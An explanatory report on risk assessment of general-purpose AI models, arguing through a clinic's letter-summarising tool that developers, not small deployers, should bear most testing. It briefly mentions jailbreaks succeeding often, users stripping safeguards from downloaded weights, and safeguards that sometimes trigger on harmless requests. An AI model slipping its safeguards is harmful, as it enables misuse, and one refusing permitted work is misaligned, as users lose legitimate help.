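# Risk assessment of general-purpose AI models when downstream users cannot assess the risk themselves

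## What is a general-purpose AI model, and what does assessing its risk involve?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many different tasks, such as summarising a letter, translating it, writing software or describing a photograph. Its developer trained it on a very broad collection of data instead of preparing it for one job. Researchers also call it a foundation model because other organisations build on it. A few companies train the most capable models, and thousands of software firms, hospitals and banks make or use products that run on them. Assessing the risk of such a model means identifying the harm that could come from it, estimating how likely and how severe that harm is, and judging whether the risk is acceptable.

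The best-known examples in late 2026 work mainly with language. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced the company's newest pair in November. Google made its latest model available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), and OpenAI's counterpart is GPT-6.2 Astra. Multimodal models handle several kinds of data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* describes a model that takes in text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound. The company's public list of model documentation, *Model cards*, has an entry for version 1.2 dated 5 November.

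The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers make these models. The core of a model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units and the connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. During pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers people prefer. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

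The risks of a general-purpose AI model are hard to assess because nobody wrote down the rules the finished model follows. An engineer could read an ordinary program's code to learn how it handles a drug allergy in a patient's letter, but someone has to test a general-purpose model to find out.

### The model and the system around it

People usually interact with a model through an AI system, which combines one or more models with instructions, data sources, tools, filters and an interface. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and links to other applications.

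Anthropic currently offers the same underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields must apply for Mythos. What a malicious person could do with the model therefore depends heavily on which product they can access.

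One product can also use more than one model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of an earlier version, explained that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries to Fable 5 on some topics. These safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes on harmless requests. A test of the Fable 5 model alone would not have covered the answers from Opus 4.8.

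### The chain from developer to patient

A clinic that receives long letters about its patients from hospitals and specialists might buy a tool that condenses each letter into a short paragraph for the doctor. The small software firm that sells the tool has never trained a model. Its program sends each letter, along with the firm's instructions, to a general-purpose model on a large developer's servers and shows the reply on the doctor's screen.

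The company that trained the model is the developer (EU law calls it the provider of the model). The software firm is a downstream developer because it builds a product on somebody else's model, and the clinic is a deployer because it uses the finished system in its own work. Both are downstream users. The patient bears the consequences of a bad summary and probably had no say in choosing the model or the product.

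Real chains can be longer. Google DeepMind (2026) built Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for reasoning about physical space, on top of Gemini 3.5 Flash. The robotics model's documentation refers readers to the Flash model card for details of the architecture. Anyone who builds a product on the robotics model has the training of both models to ask about.

How much each organisation can see and change depends on the form of access the developer sells or gives away. Bengio and colleagues arrange the options on a scale from closed to open, with examples from the models available when they wrote:

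| Form of access | What the downstream user can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted interface (Midjourney v7) | Type requests into the developer's own application | The model and nearly all of the system around it |
| Programming interface, or API (Claude 4) | Send requests from its own software, and add instructions, data and filters | The weights, the training data and the developer's own safeguards |
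| Fine-tuning service (GPT-5) | Train the hosted model further on its own examples | The weights themselves and the original training data |
| Downloadable weights (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | Run and alter the model on its own computers | Usually the training data and training code |
| Weights, data and code (BLOOM) | Study how the developer made the model as well as run it | Little, though the licence restricts some uses |

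The software firm in the example has the second kind. It can rewrite its instructions to the model or add a check that every drug name in the letter also appears in the summary, but it cannot inspect the model's inner workings to find out why a drug name went missing.

Downloading a model's weights gives the firm more control but also more responsibility. It could keep patients' letters on its own machines, which a clinic may value, and test one fixed version for as long as it liked. But while a developer that hosts its model can fix a fault for every customer at once, one that publishes the weights cannot recall them or make anyone install a correction. Users can also remove the safeguards, either deliberately or as a side effect of further training. Having the weights doesn't explain the model's answers either, because the weights are an enormous table of numbers and researchers still poorly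 understand how they produce a given answer.

### Hazard, likelihood, severity and risk

A hazard is an event or situation that could cause harm. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate. The wrong rate is the hazard, and the injury to the patient is the harm. Likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs over a stated period or number of uses, and severity is how bad the harm is. Risk combines likelihood and severity, so a rare death and a frequent nuisance can both deserve attention.

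In the clinic, one hazard is a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy. Several things must then go wrong before anyone comes to harm, and their probabilities multiply:

injuries per year = letters per year × chance that a summary omits the allergy × chance that nobody notices × chance that an unnoticed omission leads to injury

Suppose, with invented figures, that the clinic receives 10,000 letters a year that mention such an allergy, and the tool omits it from one summary in a thousand, or ten a year. If staff catch eight of these omissions by glancing at the original letter, two go unnoticed. If one unnoticed omission in twenty leads to an injury, the clinic should expect one injury every ten years. But if the doctors come to trust the tool and stop opening the originals, all ten omissions go unnoticed, and the expected rate rises to one injury every two years even though the model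 hasn't changed.

The sum leaves out severity, since a rash and a fatal reaction each count as one injury. An assessor could weight each outcome by how bad it is, but for many harms nobody has good enough numbers to do this. A common substitute is a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity on which the assessor places each harm by judgement. Some AI developers use simple versions of it.

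### The steps of an assessment

Risk standards divide the work in different ways. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) follows the four functions of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework, which are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, and the other three roughly cover the sequence most standards share of identifying, analysing, judging, treating and monitoring risks.

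Assessors identify risks first because they cannot estimate a risk they have not thought of. They work from published lists of known risks, consult specialists and people who could be harmed, and use threat modelling, a structured way of working out how a harm could happen. For the letter tool, they might list omitted allergies, invented diagnoses, and a summary filed under the wrong patient's name.

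Risk analysis estimates the likelihood and severity of each identified risk. This step includes tests of the model, trials of the tool in a working clinic, reviews of past incidents, and red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave.

The assessor then compares the result with a limit, ideally one fixed beforehand. This comparison is difficult. McDermid and colleagues note that traditional safety engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, while published tests of general-purpose models have shown jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) succeeding tens of per cent of the time. They don't call this gap hopeless, because what counts as acceptable depends on the use. In the clinic, where only staff can type into the tool, a high jailbreak rate might matter much less than missing an allergy in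 one letter in a thousand.

Treatment means acting on the risks that exceed the limit. The firm could reduce the risk by showing the original letter beside the summary, transfer some of the cost through insurance, or avoid the risk by refusing letters of a kind the tool handles badly. It can also accept the remaining risk, preferably in writing. In monitoring, the assessor then checks the earlier estimates against experience, and restarts the assessment when the model, the product or the way people use it changes. Barrett and colleagues add that organisations should keep tracking important risks they have identified even if they cannot yet measure them.

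"Evaluation" has different meanings in risk management and AI. "Risk evaluation" means judging whether a risk is acceptable, while a "model evaluation" tests what a model can do or tends to do, and is part of risk analysis. Bengio and colleagues list more than a dozen methods of analysis, including model evaluations, audits, field tests and impact assessments. In the clinic's calculation, a model evaluation could help to estimate the omission rate if the test letters and instructions resembled the real ones. It would not measure how often doctors check the originals, and someone would still have to judge how many injuries are too many.

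Test scores can also be a poor guide to how well a model does real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The study measured usefulness, not harm, but it is relevant to a clinic choosing a tool by its model's benchmark results.

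### When there is no intended purpose to start from

Traditional safety engineering, which developed around 1950 with space flight and military technology, requires engineers to know what a product is for and where it will be used. They either name a hazard and trace it back to the faults that could cause it, such as a sticking valve or a failed resistor, or start with the known ways a part can fail and work out the effects on the whole product. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot, whose safety assessment for a care home would have little in common with its assessment for a factory. In a care home the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a reliable way to disable the robot before they approach.

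The developer of a general-purpose model does not know where it will be used. The mapping stage of the US framework calls for a record of the intended purposes, types of user, relevant laws and settings of use. For a model that will summarise medical letters, draft contracts and write computer games, that record could never be complete. Barrett and colleagues therefore ask developers to identify the "reasonably foreseeable" uses, misuses and abuses. This is workable, but it leaves out any that nobody foresaw.

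The car industry's standard ISO 26262 allows a supplier to analyse a part as a "safety element out of context", without knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for a flat electric motor. A car might have one motor for each wheel, or one on the back axle and one for each front wheel, or motors at the rear only, and working through every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. A motor always turns wheels and has a short list of possible arrangements, whereas a general-purpose model has no such list and its users can go on adapting it after release.

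Developers have mostly responded by starting from capability. They ask whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack, whatever product it ends up in. This approach makes sense for dangers of that kind, because if a model lacks the ability, no product built on it can provide that help through the model alone. It suits the clinic much less well. The clinic is paying for the model's ability to summarise, and the danger depends on how often the summaries are slightly wrong and who is relying on them at the time.

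### Who knows what in the clinic's case

The developer knows what data went into the model, which tests it ran, what weaknesses it found and when it plans to replace the current version, but it may not know that the clinic exists. The software firm knows the instructions it wrote, the results of its own trials on sample letters and the complaints its customers send in. It cannot see the training data, and it knows only second-hand what doctors do with the summaries. The clinic knows its patients, how rushed its doctors are and what harm a missed allergy could do, but it may not even know whose model is inside the tool. The patient knows about the allergy and could correct the mistake if anyone mentioned it.

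The quantities needed to calculate the risk are likewise spread across the developer, the firm and the clinic. The omission rate depends on both the developer's model and the firm's instructions, so neither company can work it out from its own records. The chance that nobody notices an omission depends on habits inside the clinic. If the developer moves the firm's requests to a newer version of the model, the omission rate may rise or fall, but the clinic would see only that the summaries read a little differently.

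## Why can most downstream users not assess the risk themselves?

Most downstream users test their tools too little to find a rare error, partly because they lack money and staff and partly because the companies above them in the chain don't show them enough. A clinic could in principle test its letter-summarising tool before relying on it by running old letters through it, having a doctor compare each summary with the original, and counting the serious mistakes. Some large hospitals do work of this kind.

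### What suppliers disclose

A buyer that cannot run its own tests might hope to read the supplier's test results. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what suppliers of AI products disclose on a form with 23 open questions from the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. Two researchers scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale for how much information they contained, and the team interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

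Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top mark. Twenty-two got the lowest mark on training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. One supplier that gave a number wrote "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is little help to a buyer who doesn't know the test questions. No supplier reported a result on a public dataset, so buyers could not easily compare products.

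Some suppliers were reluctant to share information because the completed forms can become public and competitors might learn from them. But many had built their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and did not have the information. A better form would not fix that. Thirty-nine forms from one part of the US market can't establish how common such gaps are elsewhere. Developers publish reports on their own tests, but those reports also have gaps.

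Some buyers don't know who developed their model. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their predictive models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Those hospitals would not know which developer's documentation to look up.

### Testing from the outside

An emergency call centre in a US city of 900,000 people introduced a service that lets people text 911 in 55 languages and translates their messages for the dispatcher. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit to the centre in September 2025. A software company supplied the service and advertised that it used Microsoft's Azure cloud platform for the translation. According to the centre's staff, Microsoft gave no access to the model or its training data. The software company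 had not provided any evaluation results either. The service was supposed to shorten response times for people with limited English, but nobody was measuring whether it did. After repeated attempts to find out, the researchers were still not certain what kind of model translated the messages.

The centre could still send test messages and look at the translations, but it would have to guess what caused any errors. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who develop products based on language models, mostly models that other companies host. Seventeen of them had trouble turning test results into improvements. A poor answer might come from the model, the instructions, the component that searches for documents, or a combination of these. One participant asked colleagues what they would do if their product scored 0.5 for "groundedness",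 meaning how far its answers rested on the customer's documents. The best reply was that they would watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad enough score would make them withdraw the product.

That is a problem for risk assessment as well as for engineering. If the software firm rewrites its instructions after a missed allergy and the next hundred summaries look fine, the change may have fixed the fault, made it rarer, or had no effect, with the good summaries due to luck.

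Restricted access makes some tests nearly impossible. A firm whose product runs on Claude Fable 5.2 can check that the model's biology safeguards block a dangerous request. The firm would have to bypass those safeguards to find out what the model could do without them, and it would need a biologist to judge the answers.

### How many summaries would the clinic have to check?

Suppose the clinic wants to show that the tool makes a serious error in fewer than one summary in 10,000. Call the true error rate *p* and assume that errors occur independently. The chance of seeing no errors at all in *n* summaries is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the clinic needs a test so long that a tool with an error rate of one in 10,000, or worse, would get through it without an error at most 5% of the time:

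(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, this comes to

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With *p* at one in 10,000, the clinic needs about 30,000 summaries without a serious error. If an expert takes five minutes to compare each summary with its letter, the review takes 2,500 hours, or about 62 weeks of full-time work for one person.

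| Error rate to rule out | Error-free summaries needed | Expert time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 250,000 hours |

The bottom row is the kind of target McDermid and colleagues describe in traditional safety engineering. A small firm could run the trial in the top row, but it would probably miss the fault in the clinic example, where the tool left the allergy out of one summary in a thousand. The chance of seeing no omission in 300 letters would be about 74%.

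A test of 30,000 summaries is enough only if the tool makes no serious errors. If the reviewer finds one, the clinic needs about 47,400 summaries in total to support the same claim. Even a tool with a true error rate of one in 20,000, half the rate the clinic allows, would have only a 22% chance of producing 30,000 summaries without a serious error. The imaginary clinic receives 10,000 letters a year that mention a penicillin allergy, so testing for that one hazard would take three years' worth of those letters.

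A computer could do the checking. A simple check for missing drug names would cost almost nothing to run, but it would pass a summary that wrongly states that the patient tolerates penicillin. A second language model might detect that error, and three of the practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed used one as a judge. But the judge also makes errors, and if it misses half of the serious ones, the clinic needs 60,000 clean results instead of 30,000. The clinic could afford the machine time, but measuring how many errors the judge misses is expensive because someone first has to collect a good number of real errors to test it on.

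The clinic also cannot rely on the general impression its doctors form during a trial. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI (AI that produces new text or other content) in hospital work and found that output could be good on average but still contain consequential errors and need a lot of checking.

For rare conditions, no budget would be enough, because a single user has too few cases to test. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, accept that a single hospital may be unable to validate a tool on such conditions at all. By the same arithmetic, a clinic with only 40 letters about patients with a rare disease could find no errors in them and still be unable to rule out an error rate of 7%.

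### Who has the staff to do it?

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed people working in healthcare, law, education and other fields, who did test their products. Twelve began with what they called "vibe checks", informally trying the product to see whether its answers felt right. Fifteen consulted specialists such as lawyers, although several said specialists were expensive to recruit. Thirteen tried automated measures, and one described the standard benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for their purposes. Another said some teams launched products without evaluating them. The sample is small and came largely through professional networks and social media, so these numbers show the range of practices but not how common each one is in the industry.

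Users at rich companies can also struggle to assess the risk. In an earlier study of Microsoft, which van der Maden and colleagues summarise, manual testing took up about three-quarters of the effort, and only 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms. The study drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses.

The best figures on deployers come from US hospitals. In 2023, 2,425 of them answered the American Hospital Association's questions about predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of falling or of returning to hospital. Of these hospitals, 1,696 used such models, according to MedTech Dive. A University of Minnesota team led by Paige Nong found that 61% of the users had checked their models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, meaning that a model works less well for some groups of patients. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted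 predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) reported that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to run both checks. Nong's team suggested that hospitals might skip the checks because of cost, too little technical capacity, no financial incentive, underestimating the harm, or a belief that nobody requires them (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*).

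Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that in the following year, 71% of the hospitals using predictive models had checked all or most of them for accuracy, up from 63%, and 57% had checked for bias, up from 44%. The gain in accuracy checks came from hospitals that belonged to a larger group, where the share rose from 66% to 76%. At independent hospitals, it fell from 44% to 41%.

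These figures probably overstate how well hospitals could assess general-purpose models. The hospitals reported on themselves, about half of those invited replied, and the questionnaire did not cover how large or careful each test was. Predictive models are also easier to check. A month after a model estimates a patient's risk of readmission, the hospital knows whether the patient came back, and a computer can compare the estimate with the outcome. The tool's summaries are harder to check because nobody has a list of correct summaries to compare them with.

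Hospitals have taken up generative AI quickly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed answers from 2,174 hospitals and found that 31.5% used it within their electronic record systems in 2024. Hospitals that tested most of their predictive models were more likely to use it. But 27.5% of hospitals that had checked only some, few or none of their predictive models for accuracy were already using generative AI.

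A year later, the share using generative AI within the record system had risen to 61%. The share was 77% when tools outside the system were included, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which sampled 2,203 hospitals. Of the hospitals using generative AI, 85% had at least one tool from a company other than their record-system supplier. About a third of all the hospitals used generative AI to write discharge summaries, and a quarter used it to summarise a patient's chart for a transfer to another place of care, which is close to what the clinic's letter tool does.

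Small, remote hospitals had been slower to adopt predictive models, but Richwine and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other differences, they were not significantly less likely to use generative AI. In 2024, only 59% of small, remote hospitals with predictive models had checked all or most of them for accuracy, compared with 74% of other hospitals. None of these surveys reports how many hospitals test their generative tools, but the share is probably no higher than for predictive models.

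Bielick and colleagues conclude that hospitals should question whether to use AI at all where they lack the resources to evaluate it safely. That is a reasonable default for a tool that recommends treatment, but it is harder to accept for one that summarises letters if the alternative is a tired doctor skimming them at the end of the day. The doctor also makes mistakes, and the clinic has probably never measured how often.

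### Little say over the product or its next version

A large customer can refuse to sign until it sees test results. The clinic has little such leverage, because it is a small customer of a software firm that is itself a small customer of the developer. Hospitals also can't easily switch suppliers. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals using predictive models got at least some of them from the supplier of their electronic records. Few hospitals would replace their whole record system just because the supplier was vague about one feature.

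None of these studies measured bargaining power directly, but the GovAI Coalition is a useful test of it. More than 600 public bodies belong to the coalition, and suppliers generally have to submit its form to join or to sell to members. That combined pressure produced the 39 forms that Kuehnert and colleagues scored. A buyer acting alone could expect suppliers to disclose less in writing, though some suppliers shared more in conversation once they trusted an agency. Not every buyer pressed for information. One public official told the researchers they didn't care how a product worked as long as it solved the problem.

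Even if a buyer gets good answers, they apply only to the version it asked about. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. One reviewer working full time on the clinic's 30,000 summaries would have been about a third of the way through when the newer model came out. The software firm may be able to stay on the old version for a while, but the developer of a hosted model decides how long to keep running it. Once the firm switches, the old trials support a claim about the new version only if there is good reason to think it is no worse on medical letters, and a higher score on general benchmarks doesn't establish that.

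The software around the model also changes. When the local victim-support workers in Court and colleagues' study first visited the 911 centre, ongoing updates kept them from trying the translation, and they had to come back another day.

A test can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Bielick and colleagues cite a study that tracked four machine-learning models across 1.83 million patient records over two and a half years. Their performance declined gradually, most noticeably at one year, as the patients changed. In the clinic, a new letter template from a local hospital could have the same effect.

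### What deployers know that developers do not

When the victim-support workers got to try the 911 service, two of them texted it in their own languages and soon found serious faults. The system was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers belong to a Bhutanese-Nepali community that texts almost entirely in Latin letters. The Nepali-speaking worker wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. A developer could have tested the model on thousands of correctly written Nepali sentences and got an excellent score without discovering the problem.

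Faults like these are common enough to find despite the rule of three. A fault that affects one message in ten has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the first 29 messages. But the testers needed to know which messages to send, and deployers do not automatically know this. The service was already in use when the visitors arrived, and it took people who worked with refugees to think of trying Nepali in Latin letters. Court and colleagues tested the service informally at one centre and did not measure error rates, but one demonstration is enough to show that a fault this basic exists.

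Local testing can also contradict a supplier's figures. Bielick and colleagues give the example of a sepsis prediction model from Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record systems. Outside researchers found that, given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model rated the first as higher risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This was far below the advertised performance.

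Large deployers can organise this sort of work. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital where doctors from several specialties helped to develop a language-model tool, from deciding what it should do to testing its interface, with lawyers and security staff also involved. Before launch, the team demonstrated the tool in a one-hour review session. Reviewers in such a session can notice that a summary omits what a cardiologist looks for first, but they are very unlikely to see an error that occurs once in 10,000 summaries.

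Germany's Federal Office for Information Security expects every organisation to do some of the work. Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Models*, advise companies and public authorities to carry out their own risk analysis before they bring generative AI into their work. They add that developers have to deal with many of the risks during development, while others are ones that only the operating organisation can influence. For an ordinary deployer such as the clinic, the evidence supports roughly this division:

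| Risk | Can the deployer assess it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors on local letters, dialects or scripts | Yes | A few dozen well-chosen trials will usually show them |
| Staff trusting the output too much | Yes | Only the deployer can watch its staff at work |
| How much harm an error would do | Yes | It depends on the patients and on what happens next |
| Worse results for some groups of patients | For large groups | Small groups provide too few cases |
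| Rare but serious errors | Seldom | The test needs tens of thousands of expert reviews |
| Faults that a new model version introduces | Only after the change | The deployer has nothing to test beforehand |
| Private or deliberately corrupted training data | No | The deployer cannot see the data |
| Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | No | The test needs specialists and a model without safeguards |

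The software firm can test somewhat more than the clinic can. It can run the same letters through the tool with two different sets of instructions and see which set makes the tool omit more allergies. The comparison works only if the underlying model stays the same throughout, and on a hosted service the model's developer controls that.

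## Why should the developer carry most of the burden?

The software firm that sells the clinic its letter tool can test its own instructions, but the developer controls the underlying model. Only the developer can therefore do some parts of a risk assessment, and many others cost far less if the developer does them once than if thousands of customers each do them. Carrying the burden means running and paying for those tests, investigating faults that many products share, and passing on the findings. The clinic still has to watch how its doctors use the summaries.

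### Information and control

The developer, the software firm and the clinic each know part of the danger, but the developer is usually best equipped to investigate it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that deployers are often smaller and have less technical skill, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that developers generally have more resources.

Version 1.1 of the risk-management profile by Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley gives a rule for dividing the work. An organisation should take on the tasks for which it has enough information or ability to do something useful, or the "opportunity to develop capability" of that kind. It should also take on tasks for which it has substantially more of these than others in the chain.

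The words "opportunity to develop capability" matter because they cover a large developer that employs no biologists. It can't use that as a reason to leave biological risks to somebody else, because it could hire biologists, while a software firm with four staff could not.

The rule can give the same task to two companies. The developer could train the model to omit fewer allergies, and the software firm could check that every drug name in the letter appears in the summary. Both have enough information to act, so each might wait for the other, and someone still has to write down who does what.

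Developers' control over their models is a stronger reason to give them most of the burden than their greater knowledge, because they choose how much information to disclose and control is harder to share. If a developer published its test results and a full account of its training data, its customers would know much more, but they still couldn't change a hosted model, and most still couldn't afford the specialists. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording a downstream company as the owner of a finished system does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control.

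### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

Economists who study accident law reason that society pays for both accidents and precautions, so the duty to prevent an accident should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. Lawyers call this party the "cheapest cost avoider" or "least-cost avoider".

Suppose 500 clinics each make 200 summaries a day with tools built on the same model. To catch the model's errors by hand, staff would have to compare every summary with the original letter. At five minutes each, that is nearly 17 hours of work a day in every clinic and more than 8,300 hours a day in all. If the developer could prevent most of the errors with a few thousand hours of testing and retraining, that would take far less work than having the clinics catch them. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* argues more generally that a designer changes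 a product once, while its users would have to be careful every time.

The same piece reaches the opposite conclusion about malice, because a user can easily refrain from faking a report, whereas a designer has to defeat an opponent who keeps adapting. This reasoning works for ordinary dishonesty, because the law can usually find and punish the user, but it works badly for someone who wants to make a biological weapon. That person won't refrain and could never pay for the damage, so the developer may be the cheapest avoider among those willing to take precautions.

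*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several economic analyses that found AI developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders. These are theoretical studies of which rule would leave society best off, and their finding allows for exceptions.

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Sharkey (2024) applies the rule to a US Supreme Court case, *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*. One company sold bare-metal turbines, which were later fitted with another manufacturer's asbestos gaskets. Workers exposed to the asbestos sued the turbine maker for failing to warn them. The court held that the turbine maker could be liable, reasoning that the maker of the main product is often better placed than the maker of a part to warn about the danger of using the two together. Sharkey compares the turbine maker to the developer of an image generator who learns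 that users are training it further on child abuse images.

That case applies to the clinic's tool in reverse, because the software firm makes the finished product and the model is a part inside it. The court's reasoning would therefore give the firm the duty to warn doctors about the combination. Sharkey notes that a developer may still be liable for supplying a defective component, whatever its terms of service say. The cheapest avoider can thus differ between precautions for the same product.

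There is also a good reason not to place all the liability on the developer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party exempt from liability will tend to invest too little in preventing it. If the developer paid for every injury, the software firm would have less reason to build its drug-name check, and the clinic less reason to make doctors open the original letters.

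Courts have little settled practice for dividing liability among users, model providers and application developers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) listed this division as an open question. Five years later, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated this liability.

### Testing once instead of 500 times

If all 500 clinics separately ran the 2,500-hour test of 30,000 summaries, the work would take 1.25 million hours. A developer could run a test ten times as long as one clinic's in a fiftieth of that time.

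The clinics could also divide the work. If each spent five hours checking 60 summaries, they would check 30,000 between them. The saving therefore comes from testing centrally, which a hospital association or a large software firm could also organise. The developer's advantage is that it has the model before release and can hold it back or change it. An association would normally start testing when its members were already using the model.

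A central test also measures an average, which can hide much higher error rates at some clinics. An overall rate of one serious error in 20,000 summaries could mean that 490 clinics have none while the other ten have one in every 400, perhaps because their local hospital sends scanned handwriting. Those ten clinics would each have a serious error every two days. Only a local test, or a central test that included their letters, would reveal this in advance.

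Some duplication is worthwhile. If the developer's test contains a mistake, such as an answer key that overlooks an abbreviation for penicillin, the mistake affects every customer who relies on the test. Repeating the same test five hundred times would not expose the mistake, but a few independent tests on different letters probably would.

The case for repairing a fault at its source is similar. A software firm that discovers the missing allergies can add a check to its own product, but every other firm that uses the model has to discover the fault and write its own check. A repair to the hosted model also reaches products whose makers never noticed the fault. However, the same weights summarise letters and draft contracts, so a repair for one use can disrupt another. The developer therefore needs to retest widely and warn its customers before making the change.

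### One serious error every hundred days

Now suppose that the shared model causes one serious error per 20,000 summaries, spread evenly across the 500 clinics:

errors per clinic per day = 200 ÷ 20,000 = 0.01

errors in all clinics per day = 500 × 0.01 = 5

Each clinic sees a serious error about once every 100 days, and more than a third would see none in their first 100 days. A doctor who finds one cannot tell whether it was a one-off or part of a pattern, and a different doctor may be on duty when the next one appears. Across all the clinics, five patients a day get a seriously wrong summary in their records.

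If a new version of the model triples the error rate, the difference in what each party could observe grows. The table assumes that ten software firms serve 50 clinics each.

| Who is counting | Summaries a day | Serious errors before | Serious errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinic | 200 | 1 every 100 days | 1 every 33 days |
| One software firm | 10,000 | 1 every 2 days | 3 every 2 days |
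| The developer | 100,000 | 5 a day | 15 a day |

At the old rate, a day with 15 or more errors would happen by chance about once in 12 years, so a developer that counted them all could notice the change almost immediately. A software firm would need ten days to collect as many summaries as the developer sees in one day, and a clinic would need 500 days. In the first month after the change, about four clinics in ten would see no serious errors.

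The developer gets this view only if people notice the errors and report them. Suppose staff notice four errors in five but report only one in ten of those. At the original rate of five errors a day, the ten software firms would together receive two reports every five days, or one per firm every 25 days. The firms would have to forward these reports before anyone saw a pattern. The developer can't easily find the errors by itself, since the letters are confidential and it doesn't know what a correct summary would contain. If a single firm served all 500 clinics, it would be as well placed as the developer to count the errors.

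Five hundred unrelated models with the same error rate would also produce five errors a day, but those errors would have different causes, and a fault in one model would affect only one clinic. With a shared model, a single fault can make many products fail in the same way, which engineers call a common-mode failure. If hospitals adopt a new abbreviation that the model misreads, dozens of clinics can get wrong summaries on the same morning. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to check whether such correlated failures could do severe harm across several high-stakes fields at once.

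Common-mode failure also weakens backup checks. Suppose the clinic's tool omits an allergy from one summary in 1,000, and a pharmacy's tool, which checks prescriptions against the same letters, misses one allergy in 100. If the tools fail independently, both miss the same allergy in one case in 100,000. If both run on the same model and misread the same abbreviation, the pharmacy's tool may miss nearly every allergy that the clinic's tool missed, so the combined rate could approach one in 1,000. The pharmacy may not know that it shares a model with the clinic, but the developer at least knows which software firms it supplies.

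### How European chemicals law divides the work

The maker of a solvent knows how toxic it is but doesn't know every workshop that uses it. REACH, the European Union's law on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, addresses this by requiring the supplier to assess the uses it has identified. Users must then check that their own use is one of those assessed.

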